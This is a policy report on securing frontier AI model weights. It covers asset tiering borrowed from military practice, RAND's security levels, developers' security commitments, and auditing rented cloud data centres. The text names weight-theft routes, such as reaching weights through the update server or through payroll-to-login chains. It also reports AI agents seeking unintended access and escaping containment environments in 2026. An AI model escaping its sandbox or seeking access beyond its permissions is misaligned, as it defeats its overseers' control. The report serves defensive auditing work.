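An asset can qualify as critical because nothing else can do its job, or because it belongs to a group that only works as a whole, as when moving enough cargo takes all four of a base's locomotives. A substitute doesn't count if nobody has tested it or if using it would cripple another part of the mission. An asset that serves several missions gets the highest tier that any of them gives it. Tier 3 is for assets that no current mission needs but that would move up as soon as one did.

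Defense critical assets rank above these tiers. Losing one could wreck several major missions or a vital national function. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs nominates them and the secretary of defense approves the list. The department tries to keep the list short by building alternatives, so that no single loss would be so damaging.

An asset's tier then determines how often a visiting team assesses it.

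| Asset | Longest gap between assessments |
|---|---|
| Defense critical asset | 3 years |
| Tier 1 asset | 5 years |
| Tier 2 asset that shares a site with either of the above, or that a mission owner has marked as a priority | 5 years |
| Any other Tier 2 asset | 7 years |

A specialist defence agency assesses the defense critical assets, and teams from the armed services or other defence agencies assess most of the rest. Commands also assess themselves and re-confirm Tier 1 and Tier 2 assets every year, and they review each whole mission every three years.

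Each side's duties follow from what it knows. The command works out how soon the mission would suffer without the pier, and the navy works out how long a repair would take. If the command has ten days of fuel stored and the repair takes three weeks, the aircraft will be short of fuel for eleven days. Either side can close that gap. The navy, as asset owner, plans how to fix the weaknesses that assessors find and reports on progress. The command, as mission owner, says which fixes matter most to it and plans how to carry on without the pier. It could, for example, store another 30 days of fuel, and the pier might then come off the critical list. If the two can't agree on what risk is tolerable, a senior board takes up the dispute. For a defense critical asset, only the secretary of defense can accept the risk.

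These instructions show how the system should work but give no figures on how many assessments happen on time. Their logic is still sound, because the organisation that would suffer from a loss has a say in the tier, and whoever controls the asset has to do the repairs.

At an AI company, the developer is the asset owner for its own systems, and the compute provider is the asset owner for the servers it rents out. The mission owner is harder to identify, because much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on the public, which has no say in how the weights are classified. If the developer alone decides how critical its weights are, it acts as both asset owner and mission owner. A government body could instead act as mission owner and define the tiers, while the developer sorts its assets into them.

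One military practice would suit AI badly. Because the Department of Defense has little power over commercial property, it advises commands to name a privately owned asset as critical only if it stands alone and directly supports the mission, like a bridge or an airfield. Commands record outside power, water or communications as weaknesses of the asset that relies on them. An auditor who applied this practice to a rented data centre might record the cloud company's administrative software only as a weakness of the developer's assets, even though whoever controls that software may be able to reach the weights. The software needs its own tier and an owner with a duty to protect it.

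### Ten assets of an imaginary developer

Suppose a developer with one frontier model on the market, another in training and a few hundred staff sorts its assets into three tiers. An attack on a Tier 1 asset could do severe, irreversible harm to people outside the company. For a Tier 2 asset, the harm to outsiders would be serious but slower, smaller or partly reversible. For a Tier 3 asset, the harm would fall mostly on the company and its staff.

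The developer first sorts ten assets into tiers by what would happen if someone attacked each one alone. It then applies a reach rule, which gives each system the tier of the most critical asset it can reach. A system can reach an asset if someone in full control of the system could read, change or disable the asset without breaking through another defence.

| Asset | Tier alone | What it can reach | Final tier |
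|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the best model | 1 | – | 1 |
| Late checkpoints of the next model | 1 | – | 1 |
| List of unrepaired software flaws found by the model | 1 | – | 1 |
| Documents on training methods | 2 | – | 2 |
| Customers' conversations with the model | 2 | – | 2 |
| Servers that answer customers' requests | 2 | The weights they load | 1 |
| Staff login system | 3 | Any account, including those that can copy weights | 1 |
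| Software update server | 3 | Any machine that installs its updates | 1 |
| Company chat | 3 | Discussions of training methods | 2 |
| Payroll database | 3 | – | 3 |

Tier 1 has doubled from three assets to six and now includes the login system and the update server. Whoever controls the login system can create an account with access to the weights, and an attacker could use the update server to install a program on the machines that store them. Neither would appear on a list of the company's most valuable property, because the login system contains only names, passwords and permissions, and the update server holds only ordinary software.

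The rule has to follow chains of connections, which can put unexpected systems in Tier 1. Many companies create a login automatically when a new employee appears in the payroll database. If this developer also grants access according to job title, a payroll clerk could create a login with access to the weights by adding a fictitious researcher. The payroll database would then belong in Tier 1 as well. So would the chat service if an engineer had pasted a working password for the weight store into a message.

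Without the condition about breaking through another defence, the rule would put everything in the top tier and make the tiers useless, because everything in a modern company connects to everything else. Even with it, some assets may land in the top tier because of their connections, and the company can move them down by cutting those connections. If a second person has to approve every request for access to the weights, in a system that payroll cannot change, the payroll database goes back to Tier 3. If the machines that hold weights accept only updates that two engineers have signed, an attacker needs more than control of the update server to change them. The signing system is then in Tier 1, but it can be small, which makes it easier to guard and audit than a system that every laptop in the company uses.

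The list of ten assets is incomplete because it includes only those that belong to the developer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require assessors to trace what an asset depends on at least one step beyond the base's perimeter. For this developer, one step would add the cloud company's administrative tools and the landlord's power and cooling controls. It would not reach the firm that writes the cloud company's software, so it makes sense to trace dependencies further for Tier 1 assets.

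### Assets that are hard to place

The tier for an older model's weights should depend on how much the model would still help a thief, not on its age alone. Stealing it adds little harm if anyone can download an equally capable model for free. Otherwise, the old weights may still be the best that a particular criminal or small state could get, and newer training methods might improve them. Tampering also remains a danger for as long as customers use the model. The developer could write down in advance what would lower the tier, as the military does. For example, it might move the weights to Tier 2 once a freely available model matches them on tests of hacking and biology and customers no longer use the old model. The developer would also need to reassess a retired model if someone put it back into use, as the military does with its Tier 3.

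Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one's answers because the small model is cheaper to run. If tiers are based on training compute, the small model could be placed in a low tier even if it has learned the large model's most dangerous skills. The developer should test for those skills and set the tier by the result. The small model is also more vulnerable because its file is quicker to copy. That should affect the choice of protections but not the tier, which depends on how critical the model is.

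When a rival trains a model to imitate the answers of a developer's model, the developer cannot assign the copy to a tier because it sits on the rival's machines. ARI cites an April 2026 White House memorandum that identified "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American frontier systems in this way. The developer can still assign a tier to the customer interface that delivers the answers, but an audit limited to weight files would miss that interface.

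**Knowledge in employees' heads.** The Department of Defense counts people among the assets that a mission may depend on. A researcher who knows how the next model is being trained could be worth more to a competitor than a stolen laptop. But assigning a tier to a person invites intrusive monitoring, which could infringe on employees' rights. A company would do better to assign the tier to the knowledge and record which roles need it. An auditor can then check whether staff outside those roles attend the relevant meetings, and whether access ends when someone changes jobs. Sharing a method with more employees makes it easier for the company to survive a resignation, but it also gives a spy more people to approach.

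Some developers give AI agents wide access to internal systems so that they can write code and run experiments. An agent belongs in the same tier as the most critical asset it can reach, even if the underlying model is not very capable. For example, an agent that can edit the code for the next training run is a Tier 1 system. Agents may be able to reach more than their listed permissions suggest, because they can look for access that nobody intended to give them. In several incidents in 2026, agents got out of the environments meant to contain them. Developers therefore need to test what an agent can reach, and they may have to reassess its tier whenever they connect it to a new tool, which could be several times a week.

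### Under-declaration

If a higher tier brings more work, companies have a reason to put their assets in a lower one. A developer could describe a checkpoint as a test file, or plan a training run to finish just under a compute threshold. An employee hurrying to finish the form might also mislabel the checkpoint without meaning to deceive anyone.

The electricity industry had this problem when its early rules let each company choose its own method for identifying critical assets. In April 2009, NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry that fewer than a third of the companies answering a survey had reported any critical assets. Some small utilities may have had none, but he thought the results were low enough to ask companies to look again. NERC later replaced the companies' own methods with fixed criteria, such as the 1,500-megawatt threshold.

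Fixed criteria leave less room for wishful thinking, although companies can still cluster just below a threshold. AI also lacks a measure as dependable as megawatts. Training compute comes closest, but it doesn't work for the imitation model. A combination of fixed rules and judgement would probably work better. The rules would put certain assets in Tier 1 whatever the company thinks, such as any full copy of a frontier model's weights, and the rest would be left to judgement.

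The military also limits how far an asset owner can influence the result. If the mission owner and the asset owner cannot agree on a tier, the Joint Staff decides. A request to remove an asset from the list of defense critical assets must include detailed reasons and a senior officer's endorsement. Assessors can add assets that nobody declared, and they must report any errors they find in an asset's record. An auditor of an AI company could do much the same by building a separate inventory from storage records and cloud bills, then comparing it with the company's list. A large unexplained storage bill is a good place to start looking for forgotten checkpoints.

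This would work less smoothly than in the military, where everyone ultimately answers to the same secretary of defense. An auditor can report that a developer has put an asset in the wrong tier, but needs some outside authority to make the developer move it.

### A list for attackers

The other objection is that a tiered inventory shows an attacker what to steal. ARI notes that attackers have limited resources and tend to choose targets by the damage they could do, the ease of attack and the risk of retaliation. An inventory shows them where they could do the most damage, and an audit report filed with it may show them which assets are easiest to attack.

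In January 2024 an intruder broke into the online tool that still held chemical plants' surveys and security plans, although the CFATS programme had already lapsed. CISA, the Homeland Security agency that had run CFATS, found no evidence that the intruder had taken data, but warned companies that the intruder might have seen their files.

The military deals with this by restricting who can see the lists. Defence staff need a security clearance and a work-related reason. Sharing the full list outside the department requires written approval from an assistant secretary, and outsiders who get access should see only the parts they need.

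Most of the danger in disclosing an AI company's asset tiers comes from the details. Spies already know that a developer's weights are its most important files, so the entry "model weights: Tier 1" reveals nothing new. The right-hand half of the worked example is much more sensitive because it shows that an attacker can reach the weights through the update server. A developer could publish its tier definitions and the number of assets in each tier, and keep the inventory and the map of connections on its own premises for auditors to read there. A regulator would have good reason not to collect every developer's full inventory in one database. Stealing that database would help an attacker against every company at once, so it belongs in Tier 1, even though the reach rule might well put it in a low tier because it would not give access to any weights.

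## The security standards against which a company is measured

An auditor who finds that fourteen people can copy a model's weights needs a standard to judge whether fourteen is too many. Without one, two competent auditors could disagree about the same finding. A written standard also lets the company know in advance what the auditor will look for, and lets customers compare one company's result with another's.

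### Three ways to write a rule

Mitch and colleagues distinguish prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed security requirements. A prescriptive rule names a measure the company must take. An outcome-based rule sets a result and leaves the method to the company. A risk-informed (or risk-based) rule requires the company to match its protection to the threats it faces.

One safeguard from the draft SL5 standard can take all three forms. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that a thief who breaks in still cannot get the weights out, because the file is so large. The table's cap of 1 megabyte a second is invented.

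| Form | The rule | How an assessor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Fit every outgoing link with hardware that caps the flow at 1 megabyte a second | Trace every cable, check that each has the device, send a large file and time it |
| Outcome-based | Prevent the weights from leaving, and test this regularly | Plant a dummy file as large as the weights and have skilled testers try to get it out |
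| Risk-based | Set the cap so low that copying the model takes longer than the expected attackers could stay hidden | Check the file size, the choice of attackers and the evidence on detection times, then measure the cap |

If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the cap is 1 megabyte a second, a thief needs 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, to copy them. The company passes the prescriptive rule whatever happens in those 23 days, but it passes the risk-based rule only if it has good reason to think it would notice the theft in time. To make the copying take a year, it would have to lower the cap to about 63 kilobytes a second.

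Prescriptive rules are the easiest to audit, since the auditor only has to check whether a required device is present, but a company can keep following a rule that no longer makes sense. Outcome-based rules stay relevant longer but are harder to check, since a stronger team might succeed where the testers failed. Risk-based rules fit each company's circumstances but let the company decide which attackers to plan for, so a developer that assumes no state is interested in it can justify a lenient limit on risk. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) takes the risk-based approach, matching safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life, but is not meant to replace compliance frameworks.

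For a compulsory government regime, Mitch and colleagues suggest combining outcome-based, prescriptive, and risk-based standards. RAND's security levels already combine them. Stopping a given class of attacker is an outcome, the sample controls are prescriptions, and a company chooses its level according to risk.

### How RAND built its levels

RAND's researchers began by identifying 38 routes by which someone could steal model weights. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, groups them under nine headings, including compromising existing credentials and running unauthorised code, for example through a known software flaw that the company has not fixed. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists more of these routes, such as bypassing the main defences through a badly configured system, using a prompt to make a model's software run code, and picking up the signals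 that computer equipment leaks.

The researchers then estimated how feasible each of the 38 routes would be for each of five classes of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. An amateur can try a known flaw, but few organisations have the equipment and skill to read data from stray signals. Finally, the researchers drew up sample controls, which Irregular calls "preliminary" benchmarks that "roughly achieve" each level.

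This derivation makes the levels more useful than a generic checklist, because an assessor can ask which route each safeguard blocks and for which attackers. The levels also depend on expert estimates. If the experts thought a route too difficult for criminals and criminals then learned it, a company could have every SL3 safeguard and still be vulnerable to an SL3 attacker. RAND's parallel scale for training methods also has five levels, and RAND calls it "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It helps a company judge what protection it would need, but an auditor could not use it as a pass mark.

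### The 262 controls of SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, gives auditors a detailed list of 262 proposed controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency.

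The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND rates as highly feasible. If these routes come from the earlier list of 38, RAND left out seven. There are more than eight times as many controls as routes, though one control can help block several routes. RAND designed the controls to be adopted step by step within six to twelve months, so a company that started on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027. An assessor who tested five controls a day would need over ten working weeks. That fits an AAL-2 audit but would be hard to fit into the shortest AAL-1 audits.

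Many controls in NIST's catalogue have blanks for each organisation to fill in. Dual authorisation, for example, requires two people to approve "organization-defined" commands. A company could satisfy this wording by choosing only trivial commands, and one engineer could still copy the model weights. Adapting the catalogue to AI largely means filling in the blanks and adding guidance. Thiergart and colleagues used the same catalogue for SL5, and their full texts show how this works.

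| NIST control | What the SL5 draft adds | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation: two people approve chosen actions | Concentrate on operations involving protected models or their encryption keys; for operations on weights, one of the two must come from the most heavily vetted staff | Ask one administrator to try to copy a dummy model alone |
| Authorised software: block every program that is not on an approved list | Next to the weights, only tested and cryptographically signed code may run | Try to run a harmless unsigned program |
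| Control of information flows: limit what can move between systems | Hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening | Send in a harmless file with a known attack pattern and follow it |
| Insider threat programme: combine technical and personnel information to spot risks | Increase monitoring with each person's access | Take a sample of staff and compare their access with their monitoring |

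SL3 versions of such controls should be less demanding, because SL3 assumes a much weaker attacker. The measures Anthropic announced in May 2025 against non-state attackers illustrate the difference. They included limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval, rules for changing systems, and restrictions on the software that staff computers can run, but not a separate, isolated network. Some useful controls are simpler still. Another RAND list, which pairs each control with the attacks it should counter, includes storing weights on secure servers rather than local devices. An assessor can check this by searching researchers' laptops.

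The draft also leaves some values unset. The NIST control behind the bandwidth cap requires an organisation to test whether data can escape, at a frequency it chooses. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify one, so a company could technically comply by testing once a decade. An auditor should read the values a company has chosen before its list of controls.

NIST is writing an official American equivalent, a set of AI additions to the catalogue that covers parts such as training data and model weights. It recently renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. NIST plans to release drafts through 2026 and 2027 and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources (*COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline*, 2026). Until then, RAND's SL3 set has the advantage of starting from named attackers, but no law or regulator backs it.

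### SL5 and the speed of research

SL4 has attracted less separate work than SL3 or SL5, although many ordinary state operations belong at that level. Most of the work on defending against states has gone into SL5. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. One of its leaders said in the talk *Security* that May that it had about 40 people. By March 2026 it had about 100 on its technical side alone, including security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This first version of the draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes.

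At SL5, a developer would train its models and use them internally on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the systems that need direct access to the weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", with each enclave in a single building. The equipment would sit in windowless rooms with shielding against leaked radio signals. Only the most heavily vetted employees could enter unescorted, always at least two at a time.

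These rules would slow research. A researcher studying why a model gives an odd answer normally types a few lines of code, looks at the result and tries again. Thiergart and colleagues forbid such interactive coding inside the enclaves, where every program must pass testing and be signed before it runs. If approval took a day, twenty attempts would take a working month instead of an afternoon. The draft does allow quick, unreviewed experiments elsewhere on the closed network, but only on systems without direct access to the weights.

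The bandwidth cap could also restrict a developer's own use of its models. At the earlier example's 63 kilobytes a second, roughly 15,000 tokens of text could leave an enclave each second. That is plenty for a team of people asking questions, but it would support only about 300 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each, and a developer that is automating its research may want many thousands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or moving more of the work inside the enclave.

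Training across several sites would suffer most. The computers in a large training run constantly exchange corrections to the model, and under the draft any exchange above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. The group suggests using such media to synchronise sites once a day, but calls the idea speculative and accepts that training across sites may prove infeasible. If it does, a developer that had already spread its chips over several states would have to choose between meeting SL5 and carrying out its largest training runs.

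AI companies depend on other organisations to meet some of the requirements. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relies on the host computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers do not design against physical attack. Private companies may also be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. MATS, a research training programme, reports that the Task Force's head and her team are prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. These prototypes should give better evidence on the loss of speed than any current estimate.

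A developer has an obvious reason to wait for that evidence, but waiting is risky. The draft is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating its AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, by default, SL5 will probably come only after AI has reached that stage.

### What developers promise

Developers' commitments are hard to compare with RAND's levels. Of the three statements mentioned earlier, only Google DeepMind's used RAND's scale. xAI's did not specify the attacker's team or budget, so an auditor would not know how hard to test the claim.

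Anthropic has published more detail in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. The policy's ASL-3 Security Standard looks much like SL3. The 2025 version covered attacks by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, and by states using broad, untargeted techniques. But in May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, where the standard had previously excluded only those working for a state.

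The policy defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. An unhappy engineer with the right permissions would qualify, even without special cunning. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. Because ASL-3 doesn't require protection against sophisticated insiders, a company could meet it in full and still fail an SL3 audit for not stopping the people best placed to steal the weights.

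Anthropic has since moved to a third version of the policy, but according to Faisal, its risk report still leaves sophisticated insiders and some state attacks out of scope. Anthropic is at least candid about these exclusions. Because they are in writing, customers and governments can see what protection they are not getting, and an auditor can hold the company to the rest.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also disclosed weaknesses within the company's chosen scope. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A security reading, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that after-the-fact monitoring still missed some employees and some use of sensitive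 computing clusters. An SL3 assessor would consider that a serious finding, since monitoring is one of the main ways to catch an insider.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another incident from the August report, in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology content. An outsider told Anthropic about the problem after the route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, so the incident does not count against a standard for weight theft, but it is evidence that securing the weights is not enough to secure a model.

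Earlier in the year, Anthropic admitted errors in its security processes in its risk report on Mythos Preview, and wrote that the same rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". By August it had a more capable model, Mythos 5. An auditor could usefully take that statement as a standard and check whether the rigour has improved enough.

### From meeting a standard to being secure

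Even if all 262 SL3 controls work and an auditor has confirmed they are in place, criminals might still be able to steal the weights.

Faults can combine in ways that separate checks miss. In the July incidents, Anthropic had deliberately switched off its models' cyber safeguards for testing, which was reasonable as long as the models could not reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration in another company's test environment then let them reach it. An audit that checked the safeguards and the environment separately might have recorded one sensible exception and one minor fault. Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar problem inside AI chips, where a program could smuggle data out through a series of individually permitted operations. They know of two promising remedies but write that current chips lack a defence.

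Software also contains flaws that nobody has found yet. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a bug in OpenBSD, an operating system, that could crash any machine answering ordinary internet connections. The bug went unnoticed for 27 years until Claude Mythos Preview found it. Any audit of an OpenBSD machine in those years could have passed the machine despite the bug.

Defenders of standards can fairly answer both points by saying that a sound standard assumes some defences will fail. The bandwidth cap works even if an intruder exploits an unknown flaw and nobody notices. For links between buildings, the SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so one maker's mistake does not expose the traffic. Once someone finds a flaw, the company can repair it, as happened with OpenBSD.

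The layers also rest on assumptions that can go out of date. Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. A small model trained to imitate a large one might fill 100 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief could copy it in about 28 hours, compared with 23 days for the large model. The device and its setting would be unchanged, and the auditor would still mark the requirement as met. The draft also postpones measures specific to misaligned AI, which look more urgent after the incidents of 2026 than they did in March. Revising a standard often helps, but companies need time to catch up with each revision.

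The main weakness of RAND's security levels is the lack of public trials. The levels rest on informed judgement about what attackers can do, and no published experiment has set a team of the stated size against a company with the stated controls. Evidence from ordinary cybersecurity offers limited support. *Center for Internet Security white paper matches controls to cyber attack techniques* (Mitchell, 2020) reports that the Center's widely used controls mitigated about 83% of the techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Most break-ins take several steps, and an attacker who needed five techniques and chose them at random would avoid all the controls about once in 7,000 attempts. Skilled attackers would do better because they look for the 17% of techniques that the controls don't mitigate. The Center also matched its controls to a list and did not test them against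 attackers.

There is more support for using standards to remove easy routes of attack than for treating them as proof against a named attacker. Removing those routes is still very valuable, and a company learns something important from an audit that finds thirty SL3 controls missing, whatever one thinks of the levels.

The missing trial for SL3 is also affordable. An attack on the scale RAND assumes for that level would cost up to $1 million, about as much as an AAL-2 audit. A developer that believes it has reached SL3 could hire a team to attempt one and publish the outcome without details that would help a thief. The trial should include the data centres the developer rents, where existing standards also have gaps. Nobody will spend $1 billion to rehearse an attack at SL5, so claims about that level will have to rest on tests of its parts and on expert judgement.

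## Auditing the cloud companies and data centres that AI developers rent

A developer that rents its computers cannot meet a security standard alone. It can decide which of its employees may copy the weights, but it doesn't control physical access to the data centre or hire the technicians who work there. Cloud companies call this division "shared responsibility". The provider secures the machines and the software used to rent them out, and the customer secures whatever it puts on them. In practice, a landlord, a server maker and a chip maker are also responsible for some of the security, so an auditor has to find out which of these companies can show that a given safeguard works.

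### Four safeguards and the companies behind them

| Safeguard | Who operates it | Who can prove it works | Who suffers if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of the encryption keys | The developer, or the cloud company on its behalf | Whoever keeps the keys, from the record of each use | The developer whose weights the keys unlock |
| Patching of the software that separates customers | The cloud company | The cloud company, or testers it allows to attack from a neighbouring account | Every customer on the affected machines |
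| Entry to the server hall | The landlord or the cloud company | Whoever runs the doors, from badge records and test visits | Every customer with machines in the hall |
| Updates to chip firmware | The chip maker writes them; the cloud company installs them | The two companies together | Every customer whose work runs on the chips |

Encrypted weights are useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. If the developer keeps the key on its own device, the cloud company's staff can't decrypt the stored file. But chips normally need the weights unencrypted in memory to run the model, and the cloud company controls the machine. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes a partial solution called confidential computing. The hardware processes data inside a protected area that even the data centre's operator cannot read, though this protection depends on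 the security of the chips. An auditor should ask who holds the key and where the machine uses it.

Cloud companies separate customers with a hypervisor, software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones so that customers can share the hardware without seeing each other's data. Guo and Tomlinson warn of "breakout" attacks, in which a customer escapes from its own virtual machine into the underlying one. They also note that if a chip's memory isn't cleared between jobs, the next customer may be able to read data the previous one left there. A developer rarely knows who else is using the same hardware. ARI notes that Shenzhen University, which it describes as state-linked, used advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud.

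Renting whole machines avoids the shared hypervisor but makes firmware, the low-level software built into chips and circuit boards, more important. A customer with full control of a machine may be able to tamper with its firmware before handing the machine back. Guo and Tomlinson emphasize the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart and update a server remotely. An attacker who controls it can change how the server starts up, and malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstall of the operating system. The chip maker can show that it signed an update and the cloud company can show that it installed one, but neither record alone is enough.

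Physical security at a data centre depends partly on vetting the people allowed inside. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that no federal rule requires background checks or security clearances for people with access to AI data centres. Cloud companies may well run their own checks, but a developer would have to ask whether they do.

Of the four safeguards, the developer can fully control only the keys. For the other three, it relies on work that others do and that it does not see. The public also relies on that work if a stolen model would be dangerous.

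### How one audit relies on another

A developer's auditor does not usually inspect the cloud company. The auditor records a safeguard that the provider runs as an inherited control, meaning that the developer relies on the provider to operate it and on another assessor to have checked it. The auditor reads the provider's SOC 2 report or other certificate and confirms that it covers the right service, region and dates. This is sensible because many customers may share the same hypervisor, and their auditors would otherwise repeat the same inspection.

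Relying on a cloud provider's SOC 2 report has two drawbacks. The report lists safeguards that the provider expects customers to operate themselves, and the provider's own controls may achieve little if customers neglect them. The provider can also leave its suppliers out of the assessment, which accountants call the carve-out method.

In the earlier example of the server hall door, the developer's auditor marks the door's security as inherited from the cloud company, whose own audit report excludes the landlord. The landlord advertises a "Tier 4" data centre. Lee explains that this scale, from the Telecommunications Industry Association, ranks data centres by the resilience of their design, and that physical security is only one factor. All these documents can be accurate even if nobody has tested whether a dismissed technician's badge still opens the door.

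Customers can leave security gaps too. In 2019 an intruder got past a firewall that the bank Capital One had misconfigured on Amazon's cloud, and took data on about 106 million people. The bank was responsible for configuring that firewall, so an auditor could not have found the mistake by reading a report on Amazon. A US banking regulator later fined Capital One $80 million.

The simplest remedy is for the developer and the provider to sign a list that names one owner for each required control. The auditor should treat a control with no owner as a finding, and should be almost as suspicious of a control with two owners, because each company may be leaving the work to the other. Hypervisor patching would be a single entry with one owner, but "access control" would need several entries, because the developer manages its researchers' accounts and the provider manages its own administrators'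 accounts.

A developer also needs the right to check its provider's security. Contracts can give a customer, its auditor or a public authority access to the provider's records and premises. Large cloud companies have reason to resist individual visits, since any visitor could leak other customers' secrets, and many customers get a standard report instead. A developer spending billions on computing has more bargaining power than a small bank, although it has less when chips are scarce. At a minimum, its contract should entitle it to the full assessment report, including exceptions and carve-outs, and to tests of any control that the report omits.

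### The federal programme for cloud services

The US government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing their own. It has traditionally sorted services into three impact levels, Low, Moderate and High, according to how much harm a security failure could do. The provider writes a security plan for its service's level, and an outside assessor tests the controls. Under the older procedure, an agency usually sponsors the service and FedRAMP reviews the assessment.

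FedRAMP's new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that four certification classes replace the three levels. The programme now calls its approval a "certification" to distinguish it from the separate authorisation that an agency gives before using a service. An agency that reuses a certification avoids most of the testing but must still decide whether to authorise the service.

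Certified providers must also keep reporting on their security, which is called continuous monitoring. Agencies remain responsible for monitoring the services they use, as FedRAMP explains in its guidance on the change. FedRAMP (2026) explicitly makes the provider responsible for the accuracy of its certification package, even if an outside assessor helped to prepare it. These duties are a useful model for AI because neither the provider nor the customer can leave all the responsibility to the other.

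The programme lacked capacity. FedRAMP (2025) admitted that by mid-2024 it had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years, while more than 75 that agencies had already approved were waiting for its review. Mitch and colleagues, citing Congress's audit office, report that some agencies used uncertified services because of such delays. A slow audit programme can thus leave customers with less assurance than a quicker, less thorough one would.

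The queue later passed 100, and in 2025 FedRAMP put nearly all its money and staff into clearing it. GSA (2025), the agency that runs the programme, said authorisations had taken over a year on average and now took about five weeks, which it credited to automation and less paperwork. This is an impressive recovery in speed, but the figures don't measure how many faults the reviews catch.

Money is still a constraint. FedRAMP's *RFC-0023 Rev5 Program Certifications (No Sponsor Required)*, a proposal to let some providers apply without a sponsoring agency, estimates that each initial authorisation under the older procedure may cost the government hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000 each, fifty would use up the programme's $10 million annual budget. The proposal would refuse sponsorless applications at the highest levels, on the grounds that staff could better spend the time on three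 to five less demanding services.

A version of FedRAMP for AI would have to begin with the cases that FedRAMP wanted to avoid, since a cluster that trains frontier models would need the strictest review. It would probably have far fewer cases to review, perhaps dozens of sites instead of hundreds of services, so the work might be manageable with enough specialists. Mitch and colleagues sketch an extension of FedRAMP that would authorise AI developers for federal use, but they acknowledge that it would reach only companies that want the government's business.

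A certified cloud service can still have serious security failures. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the US State and Commerce departments, even though Microsoft's email service had federal authorisation. A government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. State Department staff noticed it first, using detailed logs that the department had paid extra for. A developer that relies on its provider's security controls should insist on similar logs.

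### Standards written for other buildings

An auditor who accepts a provider's certificate also relies on the standard behind it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and NIST's catalogue, with how frontier training sites work. It concluded that the standards suit the environments they were written for, but that none was designed for AI training.

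Companies usually inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a data centre, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips inside, at volumes that ordinary inspection tools may not be able to handle. An assessor could therefore correctly report that the company monitors its boundary while an intruder moves freely within it. Stopping a training run to investigate something odd also wastes expensive computing time, so the company's engineers have a reason to let the run continue.

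The administrative network is another weak point. It connects the management controllers and the tools that assign work across the cluster, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to reach thousands of machines. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends giving this network the highest level of protection. It also recommends that operators treat checkpoint stores as highly privileged systems, because existing standards do too little to protect them.

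Some security gaps are beyond any developer's control. A handful of companies supply most AI-specific hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better firmware. Commercial data-centre standards also rarely require enough shielding to contain the signals that equipment gives off, though this matters mainly when the attacker is a capable state.

The foundation proposes adding requirements for AI clusters to NIST's controls for high-impact systems, much as the SL5 draft does. This looks like the quickest way to produce a standard auditors can use, since they already know NIST's controls.

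However, the analysis covers only sites with one owner and one tenant, so it leaves out the division of duties that makes rented sites difficult. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, published in July 2026, does cover shared sites. It describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators have to defend their machines against both. But the draft leaves buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate project. The two documents agree on many of the dangers, but Bennett Tomlinson wrote the first and co-wrote the second, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

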